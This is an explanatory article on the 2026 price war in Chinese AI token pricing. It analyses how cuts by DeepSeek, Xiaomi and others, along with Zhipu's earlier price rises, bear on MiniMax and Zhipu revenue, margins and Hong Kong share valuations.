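# The 2026 AI token price war and the fall in MiniMax and Zhipu shares

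## What MiniMax and Zhipu sell, and how token prices enter their share prices

MiniMax and Zhipu are Chinese developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. They listed in Hong Kong one day apart in January 2026. Shares in both companies rose many times over, then fell more than 80% from their highs by late October. During the same months, Chinese rivals cut the price of using their models. OpenAI and Anthropic, the leading American developers, also cut prices, which narrowed the cost advantage of the Chinese models.

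How much of the fall the price cuts can explain depends first on how much of each company's revenue comes from selling model use by the token, a small piece of text that models read and write. In 2025, these sales made up less than a third of revenue at each company. The two businesses were also rather different when they listed.

### The two companies

Zhipu grew out of a research group at Tsinghua University in Beijing and became a company in 2019. Its models are called GLM. It uses the brand Z.ai abroad, and in July 2026 it changed its legal English name from Knowledge Atlas Technology to Z.AI Co., Ltd., as it announced in *Change of the English Name of the Company and English Stock* (2026).

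Models installed on customers' own servers brought in 73.7% of Zhipu's revenue in 2025, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*. The buyer, often a state-owned enterprise or a bank that will not send its data to an outside cloud, pays for a licence and for fitting the model to its servers. Changes in token prices do not directly affect this project revenue. The other 26.3% of revenue came from the cloud platform, where customers pay for use. Research and development cost RMB3.18 billion, more than four times the year's revenue.

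MiniMax sells mainly to consumers. Yan Junjie, a former vice-president of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, founded it around the start of 2022. Its best-known products are Talkie (Xingye in China), an app for chatting with invented characters, and Hailuo AI, which generates video. Consumer products made up 67.2% of revenue in 2025, and 73% of revenue came from outside mainland China, according to MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

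The same accounts show a loss of $1.87 billion on revenue of $79 million. An accounting effect makes up $1.59 billion of that loss. Early investors held preferred shares that counted as a liability, and the liability grew as the company's valuation rose. Those shares became ordinary shares at the listing. The adjusted loss, which excludes this item, share-based pay and listing costs, was $250.9 million, more than three times revenue.

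| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong stock code | 2513 | 0100 |
| First day of trading | 8 January 2026 | 9 January 2026 |
| Offer price | HK$116.20 | HK$165 |
| Close on the first day | HK$131.50 | HK$345 |
| Revenue, 2025 | RMB724.3 million (about $105 million) | $79.0 million |
| Growth on 2024 | 131.9% | 158.9% |
| Loss, 2025 | RMB4.72 billion | $1.87 billion |
| Adjusted loss, 2025 | RMB3.18 billion | $250.9 million |
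| Largest line of business | Installed models, 73.7% | Consumer products, 67.2% |
| Platform and API | 26.3% | 32.8%, with other business services |
| Gross margin | 41.0% | 25.4% |

The first-day prices come from China Innovation Watch's *Zhipu and MiniMax burn $10 for every $1 in revenue* (2026) and, for MiniMax, also from RTHK's *MiniMax share price doubles on Hong Kong debut* (2026).

Gross margin, the last row, is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, which for these companies is mainly computing. Zhipu's gross margin was 48.8% on installed models but only 18.9% on cloud services, up from 3.3% the year before. China Innovation Watch, working from the prospectus, put MiniMax's gross margin on sales to businesses at 69.4% in the first nine months of 2025. Those sales were 29% of revenue and the overall margin was 23.3%, so the margin on consumer apps was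 less than 5%. The gap between the two companies' cloud margins is so wide that they may well be classifying their computing costs differently. If the margins are comparable, MiniMax had far more room to cut token prices than Zhipu did.

### What a customer pays for

A token is often only part of a word. Customers pay by the token for what the model reads and writes, and they send requests through an API (application programming interface), which connects their software to the developer's model. *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze* (Gordon, 2026) reported that the head of China's National Data Administration gave the token a Chinese name, *ciyuan*, in March 2026 and called it a "settlement unit" between the supply of technology and commercial demand.

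Developers list prices per million tokens and charge more for output (the text a model writes) than for input (the text it reads). Many also list a price for cached input, which is text the model has already processed and reads again. Cached input costs a small fraction of the normal input price. This discount matters a great deal for agents, which are programs that carry out a long task in many steps and resend most of the same material to the model at every step.

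In a hypothetical example, a model developer charges $1 per million tokens for new input, 10 cents for cached input and $4 for output. An agent sends the model 100,000 tokens, of which 90,000 are cached, and gets 2,000 back. The new input costs 1 cent, the cached input 0.9 cents and the output 0.8 cents, for a total of 2.7 cents. Without caching, the same request would cost 10.8 cents. The developer earns an average of about 26 cents per million tokens, though its lowest uncached price is $1.

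That 26 cents is the realised price, which is what a company earns per million tokens, and it can change even when the list price doesn't. Discounts lower it, so when Zhipu ended the first-purchase discount on its coding subscription in February 2026, that alone would have raised what it earned from new subscribers. Customers' choice of model matters at least as much. Suppose half of a company's tokens move from its flagship model (the most capable and most expensive) to a flash model (smaller and faster) at a tenth of the price. The average price then falls by 45%, with no change in list prices. Z.AI's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) gives this price ratio for Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash against the older GLM-5.2.

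Price claims that are not quoted per token need checking. MiniMax told shareholders that its M2.5 model could run for an hour, writing 100 tokens a second, for one dollar. At that rate, a dollar buys 360,000 output tokens, or about $2.78 per million. The company also estimated that $10,000 would keep four agents running for a year, but that requires a price of about 29 cents an hour per agent. At a dollar an hour, the four agents would cost about $35,000.

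### From a price cut to revenue

API revenue is the number of tokens sold multiplied by the realised price. MiniMax and Zhipu have each published a formula for their own value, and neither includes price. MiniMax multiplies "intelligence density" by token throughput. Zhipu multiplies the "upper bound of intelligence" by the scale of token consumption, arguing that the company with the most intelligent model can set its price. Zhipu's formula is in effect price times quantity, with intelligence standing in for price. This substitution works as long as a company can charge more for a better model, and a price war puts that in doubt.

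A company that cuts its token price by a fraction *c* must sell 1/(1 − *c*) times as many tokens to keep its revenue the same. That means twice as many after a 50% cut, four times as many after a 75% cut, and ten times as many after a 90% cut.

After a price cut, gross profit is harder to maintain than revenue because every extra token costs money to produce. If the gross margin was *m* before prices fell by a fraction *c*, and the cost per token does not change, the same tokens earn a gross profit of *m* − *c* for every dollar of former revenue. Volume then has to grow by a factor of *m*/(*m* − *c*) to restore the original gross profit. If the cut is at least as large as the margin, no increase in volume can restore it.

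| Price cut | Volume needed to keep revenue level | Volume needed to keep gross profit level, from a 69.4% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 3.6 times |
| 75% | 4 times | Not possible |
| 90% | 10 times | Not possible |

If the table started from Zhipu's 18.9% cloud margin, every entry in the right-hand column would be "not possible". That is too pessimistic as a forecast, because the cost of producing a token has been falling quickly. China Innovation Watch reports that MiniMax cut its own cost by 45% in a year. If the cost falls that much while the price halves, a company starting from a 69.4% margin needs 2.1 times the volume to keep its gross profit unchanged, rather than 3.6 times. That is close to the doubling it needs just to keep revenue unchanged. A price cut therefore hurts gross profit much less when it follows a cost cut than when a competitor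 forces it on a company whose costs have not fallen.

The required tenfold rise in volume seems less far-fetched than it would in other industries because token use has grown so quickly. China's daily use rose from 100 billion tokens at the start of 2024 to 140 trillion by March 2026, according to official figures cited by Gordon. The country had also already been through one price war. The Hangzhou developer DeepSeek undercut the market in May 2024, and Alibaba and ByteDance followed. By January 2025, average Chinese prices had fallen 92%, according to China Innovation Watch, which meant that volume had to grow to 12.5 times its earlier level to keep revenue unchanged.

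A share price, however, already reflects the growth in volume that investors expect, as well as today's volume. If analysts expected token sales to triple at steady prices, a company that halves its price must sell six times as many tokens as it does now to meet the same revenue forecast. Its revenue can therefore grow very fast and still miss that forecast.

The size of the effect also depends on the share of revenue that comes from usage-based sales. If the realised price on Zhipu's cloud platform had halved in 2025 with no change in volume, the company would have lost about 13% of its total revenue. The same cut would have cost MiniMax at most 16%. By the first half of 2026, cloud and business services had grown to 86.5% of revenue at Zhipu and 63.4% at MiniMax, so the same cut would have cost them 43% and 32% of revenue. These are upper limits, because both platforms also sell subscriptions,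 and a change in subscription prices affects revenue only as customers sign up, renew or leave.

### Why the latest month counts for so much

Analysts of young software companies often work from annualised recurring revenue (ARR), the latest month's recurring revenue multiplied by twelve. Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie wrote in a letter at the time of the listing that the ARR of its cloud platform had passed RMB500 million, up from RMB20 million about ten months earlier, according to *First week of Z.ai and MiniMax’s IPOs* in the newsletter aiproem. The platform's revenue for the whole of 2025 was RMB190.4 million, well below the ARR, because revenue rose steeply during the year and the total includes the earlier, smaller months.

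The same property works in reverse. A platform that earns a steady RMB40 million a month has an ARR of RMB480 million. If it halves its prices at the start of a month and volume does not change, that month brings in RMB20 million and ARR drops to RMB240 million. Revenue over the past twelve months falls only about 4%, to RMB460 million. An analyst who values the business at 50 times ARR (an ARR multiple of 50) would cut the valuation by RMB12 billion, even though the published accounts have hardly changed. ARR would recover if volume doubled over the following months, but nobody knows on the day of the cut whether it will.

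This revenue is only loosely recurring, because customers who pay by the token haven't committed to buying any next month. Zixuan Li of Z.ai told aiproem that "API users are not sticky" and gave this as a reason for the company to sell coding subscriptions instead.

### From revenue to market value

Investors usually value a mature company on its profits, but neither MiniMax nor Zhipu has any. Both also had liabilities larger than their assets at the end of 2025, largely because of the investors' shares described above, so book value was no guide either. That leaves the price-to-sales ratio, a company's market value divided by a year's revenue, which can be calculated for both companies at the offer price.

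At its offer price of HK$116.20, Zhipu was worth HK$51.2 billion, or about 62 times its 2025 revenue. This is based on the 440.2 million shares in issue after the offering, according to a February 2026 filing by Knowledge Atlas Technology, and revenue of about HK$820 million, converted at the exchange rate in The Standard's *Chinas Zhipu posts 132 percent rise in annual revenue on AI boom*. MiniMax was worth HK$50.4 billion at its offer price, or about 82 times its 2025 revenue. This assumes some 305 million shares, the number implied by the market value of HK$89.8 billion that aiproem reported at a share price of HK$294. By the close of its first day of trading, MiniMax was worth around 170 times its 2025 revenue.

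Investors who pay 62 or 170 times a company's annual sales are paying for the profits they expect in later years. For example, they might expect revenue to grow tenfold, the company to then keep 25% of it as profit, and the market to pay 30 times that profit. Ignoring the discount for waiting, the company would be worth 10 × 0.25 × 30, or 75 times its current revenue. If a price war then led them to expect an eventual profit margin of 10%, the multiple would fall to 30 and the company would lose 60% of its value, even if it had kept all its customers and had not cut its prices.

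Market value is thus expected revenue times a multiple, and a price cut can affect either. If the revenue forecast falls by 40% and the multiple halves, market value falls by 70%. If analysts instead raise their revenue forecast by 50% while the multiple shrinks by 87%, market value still falls by about 80%. Rising forecasts therefore don't prove that the price war did no harm, though they do rule out the simplest explanation, that lower prices reduced expected revenue.

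One company's decision can also affect another company's shares through the multiple. The fund manager Li Zeming has said that a big price cut by one model company pulls down the whole sector. One reason to expect this is that customers who can switch easily will ask every supplier for the lowest price on offer, so investors can lower their forecasts of a company's prices before it changes any of them. Another is that investors had little basis for valuing these shares except comparison with other developers, so the valuations will move when those developers' prospects change. Investors whom aiproem interviewed in the week of the listings reasoned that if OpenAI was worth about $800 billion and Anthropic about $350 billion, then $5 billion to $10 billion seemed fair for a second-tier company.

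## January to mid-April 2026: Zhipu raises its prices and both shares climb

Token prices in China rose in early 2026 before they fell. Zhipu charged more for each new flagship model it released between February and April, and the cloud divisions of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which rent out computing power, raised their prices too. Analysts made their forecasts for MiniMax and Zhipu in those months, when prices and volumes were both rising, and some of the forecasts ran to 2030.

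### The listings

Investors wanted far more shares than the companies were selling. About 420,000 retail investors ordered more than 1,800 times the MiniMax shares first set aside for them, according to Caixin Global's *MiniMax’s Hong Kong IPO Oversubscribed 1,848 Times as AI Frenzy Builds* (2026). Zhang (2026) reported in *MiniMax's Stock Doubles in Value* that orders in the international part of the offering came to 37 times the shares available there. MiniMax rose 109% on its first day. Zhipu gained 13% on its debut and was up another 20.6% the next day, according to AFP's *Chinese AI unicorn MiniMax soars 109 percent in Hong Kong debut* (2026).

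Zhipu was still selling itself on low prices. Its coding assistant cost 20 yuan (about $3) a month, a fraction of what Anthropic charged for Claude. Xu reports in *MiniMax and Zhipu’s stellar Hong Kong IPOs supercharge China’s AI ambitions* that Zhipu's chairman, Liu Debing, said low prices would help the company win users around the world. Zhipu raised its prices about five weeks after listing.

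### Zhipu's three price steps

On 12 February, Zhipu raised the price of its coding subscription by at least 30%. Existing subscribers kept their old rates, and the company gave rapid growth in users as the reason, as Li and Cash (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Zhipu hikes prices for coding plan as demand rises*, reported. GLM-5, its new flagship, came out in the same week at a higher price per token than GLM-4.7. GLM-5-Turbo, a version tuned for agents, followed on 16 March, and GLM-5.1 on 8 April. The company's dollar price list, *Pricing*, has all four models side by side:

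| Model | Released | Input, per million tokens | Cached input | Output | Output price against GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | $0.60 | $0.11 | $2.20 | |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | $1.00 | $0.20 | $3.20 | +45% |
| GLM-5-Turbo | March 2026 | $1.20 | $0.24 | $4.00 | +82% |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | $1.40 | $0.26 | $4.40 | +100% |

Zhipu told investors at the end of March that its API prices had risen by a cumulative 83% since December. That figure is the average price gap between the newer GLM-5-Turbo and the older GLM-4.7, according to GMT8 Press' *Adjustment of the prices of some products* (2026). GLM-4.7 stayed on sale, so customers could keep using it at $0.60 and $2.20.

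OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models, offered GLM-5-Turbo at launch for $0.96 and $3.20, according to VentureBeat's *Z.ai debuts faster, cheaper GLM-5 Turbo model for agents and claws*. Those prices were 20% below Zhipu's list prices for the model and no higher than the prices for GLM-5.

By April, Chinese press reports were describing Zhipu's prices as close to those of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the comparison covered only cached input in coding work, according to TMTPost's *China‘s Top Two Large Model Firms Seeking Dual Listing*. For output, GLM-5.1 cost less than a third of the $15 that VentureBeat lists for the slightly older Claude Sonnet 4.5. Zhipu was still much cheaper than the American developers, an advantage it could lose.

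These were probably not the first increases. Most Chinese developers stopped cutting API prices during 2025, and Zhipu and MiniMax raised some of theirs, according to TrendForce's *Rising Costs and Demand Drive China’s LLM Price Jump* (2026). Zhipu's managers said on their results call that they had not raised prices in 2025, but the company's annual results list price increases among the reasons for that year's wider cloud margin.

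### Agents and the shortage of computing

The winter's extra demand came largely from coding tools and from OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent program that spread quickly among Chinese users. Agents use far more tokens than chatbots because they work in many steps. In March, Zhipu launched a subscription for OpenClaw users, priced 20% above its coding plan. The new subscription drew 400,000 users in 20 days, while the coding plan had 242,000 paying developers, according to Dolphin Research's *Zhipu (Trans)* (2026), a translated summary of the results call. KrASIA's *MiniMax’s ARR tops USD 150 million* reported that daily token use of MiniMax's M2 series of text models was more than six times as high in February as in December.

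Computing power ran short, and Zhipu apologised for unstable service after GLM-5 came out. Its managers said daily demand was one to two times what the company could serve. Alibaba's cloud division announced price increases of up to 34% on some AI computing and storage products, Baidu announced increases of about 5% to 30% on AI computing, and Tencent raised the price of some models on its agent platform by more than 400%, according to Jiemian News' *Alibaba, Baidu raise AI service prices as computing demand climbs*. The increases reversed years of discounting in China's cloud industry, and analysts expected prices to stay high, according to Caixin Global's *Alibaba, Tencent Hike Cloud Prices as AI Boom Drives Up Hardware Costs* (2026).

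This was only partly good news for MiniMax and Zhipu. Both relied on outside suppliers for computing, so higher cloud prices would also raise the cost of each token they sold.

### What the 83% and the 400% imply

Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, said on 31 March that the company had raised API prices by 83% in the first quarter while call volume rose 400%, as Mo and Chen reported for Reuters. A 400% rise means five times the volume, so if revenue per call had also risen 83%, API revenue would have grown to about nine times its earlier level (5 × 1.83).

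The company's ARR grew much less than that. It rose 3.4-fold, from about RMB500 million at the end of 2025 to about RMB1.7 billion ($250 million) at the end of March, according to Wallstreetcn's *Wall Street on KNOWLEDGE ATLAS Earnings* (2026). If call volume really grew fivefold over the same period, average revenue per call fell about 32%, even though GLM-5-Turbo cost 83% more than GLM-4.7.

This could have happened because some customers stayed on cheaper models, existing subscribers kept their old rates, and agents' calls consist largely of cached text. The two figures may also cover slightly different periods. The starting ARR is uncertain too, because Wallstreetcn also describes the same ARR as a 6.4-fold increase since the start of the year, which would mean revenue per call rose by 28%. The lower growth rate looks more likely, since KrASIA's *China’s Z.ai reaches USD 1 billion in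 ARR* later reported fifteenfold growth between January and July, which implies a starting ARR of about $67 million, or some RMB460 million. On either reading, the average price of a call rose by much less than 83%.

JP Morgan took Zhipu's 83% price rise and 400% growth in calls as direct proof of pricing power, but they are weaker evidence than that because demand was also growing for other reasons. Taken alone, the two figures would imply that volume grows by almost 5% for every 1% added to the price, and nobody believes that customers respond this way. If the agent boom would have multiplied Zhipu's calls by eight at the old prices, the price rises reduced its potential volume by more than a third. If the boom would have multiplied calls only by five, the price rises didn't reduce volume at all. Zhipu's figures fit both cases. MiniMax's volume grew just as fast while it was advertising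 how little its models cost to run.

The shortage makes the figures even harder to interpret. A company selling all its computing capacity can raise prices without losing volume, because waiting customers will replace those who leave. Its volume then depends on how much capacity it can add. This lasts only until supply catches up or a rival offers something similar for less.

Zhipu's managers were more cautious than some of the analysts. They said on the call that they had only "half a quarter of data" since the increases began, and acknowledged that higher prices reduce cheap, high-volume use. But they still expected their prices to hold, arguing that simple chat would become cheap or even free while customers with difficult work would keep paying for the best model because they cared about the return. The managers estimated that a Chinese IT worker earning $33,000 a year could spend 5%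 of that, or about $138 a month, on AI subscriptions, which was well above what Chinese developers were charging. How much customers would actually pay also depends on competitors' prices, and the managers were assuming that the best model would have few close substitutes.

### From two good months to forecasts for 2030

MiniMax announced in March that its ARR had passed $150 million in February, nearly twice its revenue for all of 2025. A month later, Zhipu's ARR was $250 million for its platform and API business alone, about 60 times what it had been a year earlier. Zhipu's managers were aiming for $1 billion by the end of 2026.

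After Zhipu's results, JP Morgan forecast revenue of RMB3.19 billion for 2026, RMB19.7 billion for 2028 and RMB98.8 billion for 2030, according to Wallstreetcn. The 2026 forecast was not outlandish, since at March's pace the platform alone would bring in more than half of it over a year. The 2030 forecast is 136 times the company's 2025 revenue, and most of JP Morgan's valuation depended on it. The bank multiplied its 2030 profit forecast of RMB20.4 billion by 30 and discounted the result to the end of 2026 at 15% a year. With 440 million shares, that comes to roughly HK$900 a share, close to the bank's new target price of HK$950.

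A target built this way is very sensitive to token prices because the forecast profit is only about a fifth of the forecast revenue. If prices in 2030 were 10% lower than the bank assumed, with volume and costs unchanged, revenue and pre-tax profit would each be RMB9.9 billion lower. That would cut both the profit and the target price by almost half. The true effect would be smaller, since some of Zhipu's revenue does not depend on token prices and its costs might fall too. Even so, a price cut small enough to leave revenue growth strong could remove a large part of the share's value.

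Analysts had similar expectations for MiniMax. In April, their average forecast was for revenue of $219 million in 2026 and $5.8 billion in 2030, according to Jain (2026). Revenue would have to more than double each year, on average, to reach that level. They expected sales to developers and businesses, the part of revenue most exposed to token prices, to grow from $96 million to about $2.8 billion. They also expected each paying user of the consumer products to bring in $40 in 2026, up from $22.

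### The shares up to mid-April

Zhipu's shares rose about 120% to a record HK$492 in the week it released GLM-5 and first raised its prices, according to Bloomberg's *Zhipu’s 120% surge in HK highlights China’s new AI market favorites* (2026). MiniMax gained around 40% that week, while the Hang Seng Tech Index barely moved. JP Morgan had named the two companies its top picks, but Zhipu was already trading above the bank's year-end target of HK$400. Bloomberg also noted that thin trading may have exaggerated the moves.

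The case for buying the shares that month relied heavily on how few other listed companies in the world built large language models, which left little choice for investors who wanted a stake in that business alone. According to the Taipei Times (2026), fund managers also argued that foreign models' limited access to China left the home market to local developers. This argument applied better to Zhipu than to MiniMax, which earned most of its revenue abroad and competed directly with American developers. The rising valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic also raised what investors thought a Chinese developer might be worth.

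In March, OpenClaw became the main reason to buy MiniMax shares. The framework supported MiniMax's models directly, and the company had launched an assistant built on it. The shares rose 24% on 9 March and another 22% on 10 March, to close at HK$1,220. Jiang reported in *MiniMax shares surge as OpenClaw boom fuels AI rally* that UBS had begun its coverage with a buy rating. The shares peaked on 18 March at about HK$1,330, when the company was worth around HK$410 billion. That was about 660 times its 2025 revenue and about nine times analysts' forecast of its 2030 revenue.

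Zhipu's shares closed 32% higher on 1 April, at HK$915, after it reported its results, according to Liu (2026) in *Zhipu’s Stock Soars After Chinese AI Startup's Annual Revenue More Than Doubles*. Wallstreetcn's *KNOWLEDGE ATLAS Raises Prices by Another 10% and Releases GLM-5.1, Stock Surges!* (2026) reported that they were up about 16% during trading a week later, on the day Zhipu released GLM-5.1 at a higher price. Investors had come to treat a price rise as good news about the product. Morgan Stanley also recommended the shares, though its target price of HK$560 was below the market price even before the results.

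Vey-Sern Ling of the bank Union Bancaire Privée warned in February that both adoption and revenue were still highly uncertain. Mak gave the most specific warning on 27 February in *China's AI labs careen towards EV-style crunch*, a column for Reuters Breakingviews. She compared MiniMax and Zhipu with Nio, a Chinese maker of electric cars whose shares rose tenfold after its listing and then lost more than 90% as the industry fell into a price war. Nio had listed at about six times its annual sales, while MiniMax and Zhipu were trading at more than 100 times the revenue forecast for the next twelve months. Mak expected rich companies such as Alibaba, which had spent over $400 million on Lunar New Year giveaways for its Qwen chatbot, to force AI developers into a price war too. She also estimated that Zhipu had enough cash for roughly three years.

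Her column appeared about three weeks before MiniMax's shares peaked, while Zhipu's kept rising into the summer. By 12 April, MiniMax was trading a little over 470% above its offer price, according to Gordon, which puts the shares at around HK$940. They had fallen nearly 30% from their high in under four weeks, before DeepSeek made its first big price cut of the year.

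## Late April to mid-June 2026: DeepSeek's cuts and MiniMax's halved M3 price

DeepSeek, the Hangzhou developer that had started China's price war of 2024, released a preview of its V4 models on 24 April 2026 (DeepSeek, 2026). Within days it cut the price of the larger model by 75%, and a month later it made the discount permanent. Xiaomi, Tencent and ByteDance followed with cheap offers, and MiniMax gave up a planned price increase on its new flagship. By mid-June, MiniMax and Zhipu shares had lost about half their value in two weeks. But Zhipu's shares had reached a record a week after DeepSeek announced its permanent cut, which makes it hard to attribute the fall simply to DeepSeek's cuts.

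### What DeepSeek charged before and after

V4 came in two sizes, the flagship V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash. Both are open-weight, so other companies can run them and sell access. They can also take in a million tokens at once, compared with 128,000 to 256,000 for most Chinese models, according to Song's *DeepSeek unveils 1M-context V4 model, open-sources system*.

DeepSeek almost immediately cut the price of cached input to a tenth on all its models and offered V4-Pro at 75% off until 5 May. Gülen (2026) dates the announcement to Saturday 25 April, while The Next Web's *DeepSeek cuts V4-Pro prices by 75%* (2026) refers to a post on X on Monday 27 April. DeepSeek later extended the discount to the end of May. On 22 May it announced that V4-Pro would stay at a quarter of its original price (Zhang, *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent*).

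The launch prices in yuan below come from Longport's *DeepSeek V4 Shockwave*, and those in dollars come from EvoLink (2026). The later dollar prices come from DeepSeek's developer page.

| Price per million tokens | At launch | After the cuts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro, input | 12 yuan ($1.74) | 3 yuan ($0.435) | −75% |
| V4-Pro, cached input | 1 yuan ($0.145) | 0.025 yuan ($0.0036) | −97.5% |
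| V4-Pro, output | 24 yuan ($3.48) | 6 yuan ($0.87) | −75% |
| V4-Flash, input | 1 yuan ($0.14) | 1 yuan ($0.14) | None |
| V4-Flash, cached input | 0.2 yuan ($0.028) | 0.02 yuan ($0.0028) | −90% |
| V4-Flash, output | 2 yuan ($0.28) | 2 yuan ($0.28) | None |

The price of cached input on V4-Pro fell the most, to one-fortieth of the original, because both the cut to a quarter and the cut to a tenth applied to it.

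The 75% figure makes the cut look larger than it was for DeepSeek's existing customers. V4-Pro's launch price had lasted only a few days. DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, cost $0.42 per million output tokens, according to SUFE's *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*. V4-Pro launched at more than eight times that price and still cost about twice as much as V3.2 after the discount. V4-Flash was a third cheaper than V3.2 from launch.

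Competitors had to worry about DeepSeek's new price, whatever the size of the cut. V4-Pro now cost $0.44 per million input tokens, less than half the $0.95 charged for the Chinese model Kimi and less than a tenth of the roughly $5 charged for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Caixin's *DeepSeek Cuts Flagship AI Model Prices by 75% as Funding Round Looms* (2026). V4-Pro was not as capable, however, and the testing company Vals AI ranked it ninth in the world in May.

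The gap was even wider for agents, which send mostly cached text. On V4-Pro, the agent request from the earlier example (100,000 tokens in, 90,000 of them cached, and 2,000 out) cost 3.7 cents at launch and 0.64 cents after the cuts, a fall of 83%. DeepSeek therefore needed almost six times as many of these requests to earn the same revenue. On Zhipu's GLM-5.1, the request cost 4.6 cents at the April list price. That was about a quarter more than DeepSeek's launch price and seven times its price after the cuts, although Zhipu had not changed its own prices.

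DeepSeek cut its API prices while Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese cloud companies were raising theirs. According to Zhang, the price of the high-bandwidth memory used with AI chips had risen more than sixfold in six months.

### Why DeepSeek could charge so little

DeepSeek sets its prices from the cost of its equipment. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that the API business aims to earn back the cost of its machines in ten months, according to Zhou (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, an English adaptation of an article in the Chinese business publication LatePost. He considered that return acceptable and saw no need to set prices to maximize revenue or profit. A transcript of the meeting later leaked, though the newsletter writer Linas notes that DeepSeek has not confirmed it is authentic.

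The ten-month rule implies a gross margin of 83.3% if a server lasts five years and has no costs beyond its purchase price. A server that costs 60,000 yuan must bring in 6,000 yuan a month to earn back its cost in ten months. Depreciation, which spreads the purchase price over the server's 60-month life, is 1,000 yuan a month, leaving a gross profit of 5,000 yuan.

The result assumes the machine stays busy at the same prices for five years. Depreciating it over three years lowers the margin to 72.2%, and electricity and networking costs would lower it further.

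DeepSeek's actual margin seems to have been very close to the first figure. Its API business had a gross margin of 82.9% in the first seven months of 2026, according to 张's *DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%*, a Chinese account of a report by The Information. In early 2025, DeepSeek published an analysis showing a daily profit of 545% over cost on its R1 model, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. That converts to a similar gross margin of 84.5%, although Linas describes it as a theoretical margin.

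The 82.9% is an average over several models and includes almost four months before V4 came out, so V4-Pro's margin could be different. But if the ten-month payback on equipment is based on V4-Pro's reduced price, the launch price would have paid for the equipment in two and a half months, at a margin of about 96%. The 75% discount would then have returned V4-Pro to DeepSeek's usual pricing, and the company would have had no reason to expect a loss from it.

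DeepSeek's costs are low partly because of how its models work. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, the numbers learned in training, but uses only 49 billion of them for each token. When it handles a million tokens of text, it needs 27% of the computation per token that V3.2 needed and 10% of the memory for cached text, according to SemiAnalysis. These savings give DeepSeek an obvious reason to charge 90% less for cached input, especially when memory is expensive, though they will be smaller on short texts. Analysts cited by Zhang also credited DeepSeek's work on Huawei's Ascend chips and the larger number of customers sharing its fixed costs.

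An industry insider told the Chinese newspaper Global Times in June that DeepSeek's prices were approaching the cost of electricity alone. That claim is hard to reconcile with a gross margin above 80%.

Gross margin leaves out research and most salaries, and DeepSeek was still losing money. It had revenue of about RMB475 million in the first seven months of the year, according to The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025*. According to the Chinese account, it made a net loss of RMB715 million and spent around RMB11 billion on AI infrastructure in the same period. DeepSeek could afford low prices because it also had investors' money. Its first outside funding round raised RMB50 billion, 40% of it from Liang, according to Momentum Asia.

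DeepSeek also had less revenue at risk than Zhipu. It averaged about RMB68 million a month from January to July, while Zhipu's platform alone was earning about RMB142 million a month by the end of March. Zhipu would have needed a gross margin of at least 86% on GLM-5.1 to match V4-Pro's price on the agent request without selling at a loss. Its cloud margin was 18.9% in 2025 and had probably improved after the spring price increases, but not to 86%.

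### Xiaomi, Tencent and ByteDance

Most Chinese developers estimate what a model costs to run, but choose its price band by comparing its performance and price with those of rival models, according to employees LatePost interviewed for the article that Zhou adapted. The article describes DeepSeek and Xiaomi as exceptions. If most companies set prices by comparison, one company with low costs can pull down the others' prices.

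On 27 May, Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars, cut the API prices of its MiMo-V2.5 models by up to 99%, describing the cuts as permanent in its *MiMo-V2.5 Series Price Adjustment Announcement* (2026). It also stopped charging more for longer inputs, so the largest cuts probably applied to long or cached inputs. Subscribers got five to eight times as much use for the same fee, which lowered the price per unit of use by 80% to 87.5% for anyone who used the full allowance.

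Xiaomi credited its engineers, who had reduced the cached data moved between different kinds of memory to nearly a seventh of its former volume and made room for almost five times as many cached tokens. Even if the whole cost of cached text had fallen to a seventh, that would justify a cut of only about 86%. The rest of the 99% cut has to come from the old profit margin, other savings or Xiaomi accepting a loss. Xiaomi was willing to spend money to attract developers, since it had just given away 100 trillion tokens in about four weeks. That was a lot for one company to give away, though it was less than one day of China's total token use in March.

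In June, Tencent Cloud cut the prices of the DeepSeek V4 models on its platform by up to 97.5%, according to Zhou. This equals the total reduction in DeepSeek's own price for cached input on V4-Pro, so Tencent was probably matching it. A cloud company that sells an open-weight model competes with the model's developer. If its machines are less efficient than the developer's, it earns a lower margin at the same price.

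Tencent also cut the price of its own Hy-MT2-Pro model by nearly 70%, according to *AI for less* (Jiang, 2026). Alibaba offered its newest model, Qwen3.7-Max, at half price during the 618 shopping festival in June. That discount was temporary, unlike the cuts at DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

In mid-June, ByteDance introduced Seedance 2.0 Mini, a video model that cost 23 yuan ($3.40) per million tokens, half the price of the standard version. Customers who supplied a video instead of an image as the starting point paid 14 yuan, according to Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026). ByteDance did not cut the price of the standard version. MiniMax, whose Hailuo AI also generates video, now faced new competition in video as well as in text models.

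### Falling costs or a fight for market share

The people Global Times interviewed mostly attributed the cuts to better technology and cheaper computing. One technician mentioned caching, Chinese-made chips and lower electricity costs. The analysts in Jiang's article agreed that costs were falling but said companies were also using discounts to gain market share. Bank of America Securities found only limited differences in capability between the leading Chinese models, which makes price an obvious way to compete. Wendy Chang of MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, thought very cheap tokens could win Chinese developers a share of the world market even if profits did not follow right away.

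The two explanations are compatible, and Zhang gives both for DeepSeek, but they lead to different forecasts. A company can keep a price that covers its costs indefinitely, while a company selling below cost will eventually have to raise its prices or find more money. Cuts based on lower costs were therefore worse news for MiniMax and Zhipu shareholders, unless the two companies' own costs were falling as quickly.

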